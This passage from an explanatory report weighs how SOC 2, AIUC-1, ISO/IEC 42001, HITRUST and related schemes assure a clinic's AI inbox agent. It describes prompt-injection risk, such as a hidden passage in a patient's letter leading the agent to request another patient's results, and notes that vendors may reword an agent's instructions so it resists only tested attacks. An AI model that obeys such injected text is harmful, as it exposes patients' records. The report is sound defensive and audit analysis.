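An agent doesn't fit neatly into these components, because its instructions work partly like software and partly like a procedure, and its memory is data that can change its behaviour. The vendor could describe the agent under software only as "AI-assisted messaging". A US clinic that read this phrase would not learn that the agent can open records and send documents, so it could not tell whether the auditor's tests covered either action.

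Clinics and vendors can use the consultation to ask for more detail. For the inbox agent, a useful description would fit on a page. It would list the model and its provider, each tool, the sources of untrusted content, the actions that need no approval, what the agent remembers, and the number of model versions used during the period. SOC 2 reports go only to a restricted group of readers, usually under a confidentiality agreement, which should address any vendor concern that listing the tools would help attackers.

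### AIUC-1 and the joint offering

The AICPA has also backed AIUC-1, a standard written specifically for agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that certifies and insures them. On 19 October the two organisations announced an assurance product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

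AIUC released the AIUC-1 standard in mid-2025. According to an announcement by KPMG, which has had one of its own AI products certified, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a US research organisation. The standard has six categories: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Each contains requirements, some compulsory and others optional.

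A vendor goes through these steps:

1. *Preparation.* AIUC's staff help the vendor close gaps in its policies, working practices and software.
2. *Attack tests.* AIUC tests the agent for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful output and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model generates. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by a security firm, puts the number of scenarios at more than 5,000 and notes that AIUC updates them every quarter.
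3. *Audit.* An accredited firm compares the evidence, including the test results, with the standard. Schellman, an American audit firm, emphasises that it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits.
4. *Certificate.* The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to Sensiba, another audit firm.
5. *Retests.* The tests continue every quarter and the audit takes place once a year.

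The number of auditors is growing. Coalfire received provisional accreditation in May (Coalfire, 2026), and BSI offers the part of the audit that covers policies, processes and operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

AIUC-1 appeals to the clinics mainly because someone other than the vendor attacks the agent. A SOC 2 auditor may do this too, but AIUC-1 requires it for certification. The tests for unsafe tool calls are the most relevant, since they could reveal that a hidden passage in a letter makes the agent request another patient's results. Testing every vendor's agent with the same scenarios also makes the results easier to compare, if the vendors disclose them.

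Like other adversarial tests, the 5,000 scenarios can't give the clinic a failure rate. AIUC tests the vendor's product, not the clinic's referral list. If the vendor changes the model the day after a retest, the new model may run for almost three months before the next retest.

The security executive Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. The clinic should also ask which optional requirements the vendor chose to meet, how many scenarios the agent failed at first, and whether the vendor corrected those failures in code or by rewording the agent's instructions. If the vendor changed only the wording, the agent may resist only the attacks used in the test.

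### An insurer behind a standard

AIUC earns money from both certificates and insurance. Its supporters see this as an advantage because an insurer that certifies unsafe agents will have to pay for the damage. An agent that nobody will insure would also be very hard to sell. Neely (2026) argues in *AIUC $40m*, a commentary on the company's $40 million funding round, that insurers that put a price on hijacked agents and data leaks will discipline companies faster than any governance framework.

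American fire insurers set a precedent by supporting Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894. Faulty wiring cost the insurers money, so they had no reason to want lenient tests.

But fires happen often and mostly one at a time, so insurers soon learn whether a test predicts them. They can learn far less from a rare attack that hits all the vendor's clinics at once. Suppose such an attack would cost $30 million, and its true probability is either 1 or 5 per cent a year. The fair premium would be $300,000 at 1 per cent and $1.5 million at 5 per cent. The chance of ten years without an attack would be about 90 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, so an insurer that saw none in that time would still have little idea which premium was right. It could use a weak test to certify agents for a decade without discovering that the test was weak.

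The incentive also depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC arranges policies and another insurer bears the losses, AIUC has less to lose from a bad certificate, though its reputation with that insurer would suffer. If a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC has no claim to pay. A policy also covers what the vendor or clinic owes to others, which may be far less than the harm, because a patient whose psychiatric letters reach her employer, for example, may never sue.

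AIUC has a conflict of interest. It helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, accredits the auditors and issues the certificates, and it may lose the business of vendors that fail. ISO certification rules are stricter and bar a certification body from consulting on the management systems it certifies. Using outside auditors only reduces the conflict, because they rely partly on AIUC's test results and need its accreditation to keep doing these audits.

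The AICPA has warned accountants about a similar dependence on companies that sell SOC 2 software. Any arrangement that limits an accountant's ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies can threaten independence, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*. The same test makes sense for the joint offering, so an accountant should be able to see the full record of each attack and repeat some attacks without AIUC's help.

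The certificate is still worth considering despite the conflict. Companies also choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors, and AIUC's tests produce evidence that most SOC 2 reports lack. But the insurance argument is weaker than it appears, and a clinic shouldn't accept it in place of the test results. It is more useful to ask vendors, as Neely suggests, who insures their agent and what the policy excludes. If the insurer refuses to cover prompt injection, the clinic learns how a company with money at stake views that risk.

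### Other AI certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies ISO 27001's method to AI systems and adds an assessment of their effects on people. Its reference controls include testing AI systems, monitoring them in operation and keeping event logs. The vendor decides which tests to run and what counts as a pass. An auditor checks that these choices are sensible and that the vendor followed its own plan.

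Certification bodies were already issuing these certificates in 2024. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for these bodies to the general rules for certifying management systems (ISO, 2025). The requirements are meant to make auditors more competent and consistent. A clinic should therefore check that the certification body is accredited and works to ISO/IEC 42006, especially if the certificate is an early one. Under the new standard, auditors still assess a management system and don't have to test the agent by attacking it.

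The market for these certificates is growing, and PwC Canada (2026) began offering certification in February. Sensiba says ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 overlap in governance and data security, so a company can work towards both at the same time. Zeltser recommends checking for both, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation around it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue with separate audit guidelines for different parties in the supply chain. For companies that build AI applications, *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells auditors to obtain existing reports, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, check that AI risks were in scope, and look for records of test attacks by independent specialists. For organisations that use AI, such as the clinics, *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* covers audit rights in suppliers' contracts, logs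 of how employees use AI tools, and the location of data. A clinic could use these guidelines as a free checklist without seeking a certificate.

The Cloud Security Alliance also runs the STAR Registry, a public list of companies' security assessments, and added AIUC-1 certification to it on 30 June (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Because the alliance helped develop AIUC-1, the listing is not an independent endorsement.

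HITRUST, whose security certificates are common in American healthcare, offers one for AI systems. Its specification covers prompt injection, poisoned data and models, compromised suppliers, and the filtering of inputs and outputs, and it requires an inventory of AI systems. This is the most detailed list of security measures among the certificates covered here that US clinics already know. An outside assessor checks the measures, and HITRUST then certifies against its own standard, as AIUC does.

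| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who attacks the agent |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, 2017 criteria | The company's controls, against its own commitments | Nobody, unless the company or auditor chooses to |
| AIUC-1 | The agent and the practices around it | AIUC, every quarter |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system for AI | The vendor, if its own plan includes such tests |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls for each party in the supply chain | Specialists the vendor hires, whose records the auditor checks |
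| HITRUST AI certification | Security measures for an AI system in use | Mainly the vendor, as one of its measures |

A vendor that collected all five would have to show much of the same evidence, such as access reviews and supplier lists, several times, and the clinics would gain little from the repetition. They would learn more about the inbox agent from a SOC 2 Type II report and one set of independent attack tests than from three certificates showing that the vendor's management is well run.

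NIST's planned controls for agents might eventually give these schemes a common basis.

### Templated SOC 2 reports

New criteria won't help much if auditors don't examine each company they audit. Dozens of firms now sell software that collects evidence for SOC 2, and some promise results in weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Only accountants can sign the reports, so some of these firms refer customers to networks of small accounting practices. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. If 20 partners signed 2,000 reports a year, each would be responsible for about two a week.

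Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the journal that a reader could compare any five reports from such a practice and find them identical apart from the client's logo. *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (Kelly, 2026), a June article for internal auditors, similarly urges company boards to question cheap reports from "SOC audit mills".

The critics have a commercial interest, since O'Brien works for Schellman and the other accountants in the article also work for firms that compete with the cheap providers. The software firms reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. They have a point, because a program that copies settings directly from a cloud system is more reliable than a folder of screenshots. Standard text isn't always a fault. For example, every vendor should face the same attack scenarios, and two companies with the same login system can have the same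 control.

A template does the most harm in the risk assessment. An agent that mails test results and a program that prints invoices have very different risks, and a template that suits both won't cover hostile text in a patient's letter. The auditor then tests the listed controls, finds no exceptions and issues a clean report. A rushed auditor may also rely too much on inquiry, as the journal notes, and accept the vendor's statement that the agent can't send documents to strangers.

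The AICPA is tightening peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. In May 2026 it told reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If deadlines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, the reviewer may select several files, often about five, from different partners and look for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests. If the firm didn't adapt an engagement to the client's risks, that engagement counts as "nonconforming", according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The firm may then have to change its quality management or have an outsider check completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early.

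Five files are a small sample, but they are enough to reveal a reused template, because it appears in nearly every file. They would be much less likely to expose a firm that does careless work for only a few clients. Firms normally have a peer review every three years, so one that passed in spring 2026 may not face the new procedure until 2029. Peer reviewers also check whether the auditor followed professional standards, but an auditor could do so under the present criteria without ever testing the agent's decisions.

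The clinic can do part of the check itself by asking for the accounting firm's latest peer review result and searching the SOC 2 report for the agent's tools, the model provider and the recipient check. If none of these three appear in the report, it may be a template, or the auditor may have left the agent out. In either case, the clinic shouldn't rely on the report as evidence about the agent.

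### SolarWinds

Critics of security certificates often cite SolarWinds, an American software company, as an example of a company that was certified while compromised. Intruders, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, were in its network by September 2019. In early 2020 they placed a program on the server that built Orion, the company's network monitoring product. During each build, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the finished product with its genuine digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed it before the security firm FireEye exposed the attack in December 2020.

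SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates cover particular services, and customers ran Orion on their own computers. An audit of the company's hosted services would not have had to include the server that built Orion, so an auditor did not necessarily make a mistake.

Even an audit of that server might have found nothing. An auditor who read the source code would have seen the original file, and one who checked the signature would have found it valid. Audit tests would also miss the hostile email at the clinic, because in both cases none of them covers the point where the attacker interferes.

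SolarWinds later began building its software in separate environments and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to change every build in the same way to avoid detection. The clinic's equivalent is to compare the vendor's log with its own mail server's log. An auditor can test whether somebody does this every day and follows up on the differences, which would be better evidence than another check of the login.

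### What a certificate can prove

Many accountants think the existing rules are enough if auditors apply them properly. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), the Canadian and American institutes present accountants as well placed to provide assurance on AI. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* bases a similar case on their independence, objectivity and licensing. The inbox agent example partly supports the view that the existing rules are enough, because a good auditor can already treat prompt injection as a risk under CC3.2, the agent's broad access as a weakness under CC6.3 and an untested model as an unauthorised change under CC8.1.

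But all of this depends on the auditor's initiative. SOC 2's risk criteria work only if somebody at the vendor or the accounting firm knows how agents fail, and an accountant can be independent and licensed without ever having seen a prompt injection. The market for quick reports makes it less likely that anyone will take the time to learn about these failures.

Others therefore want criteria written for agents, like those from AIUC and its partners. With a fixed list of attacks, a vendor can't pass simply because nobody thought of the risk, and a buyer can compare two products. The AICPA accepts part of this argument in its draft. A Cloud Security Alliance paper from August 2026 predates that draft by two months, so any gap it identifies in SOC 2 needs checking against the new points of focus. Vendors will prepare for the attacks on a fixed list, however, and may neglect others. Quarterly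 updates reduce this problem, but attackers can use new methods between updates.

Sceptics are largely right that certificates are weak evidence of what an agent's model will decide. A certificate covers a past version and a limited set of tests, while the clinic relies on the current version to handle new mail. But this objection doesn't apply to limits set in ordinary code, where a test result holds until somebody changes the code, its settings or the referral data.

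A certificate is therefore most useful when the vendor has put the important decisions outside the model. Suppose two vendors offer the Spanish clinic similar agents. One has ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates but lets the model decide who may receive documents. The other has only a SOC 2 Type II report, in which the auditor describes submitting 30 forbidden requests and seeing the program refuse them all. The clinic should prefer the second vendor and ask it to have an independent team attack the complete agent before launch.
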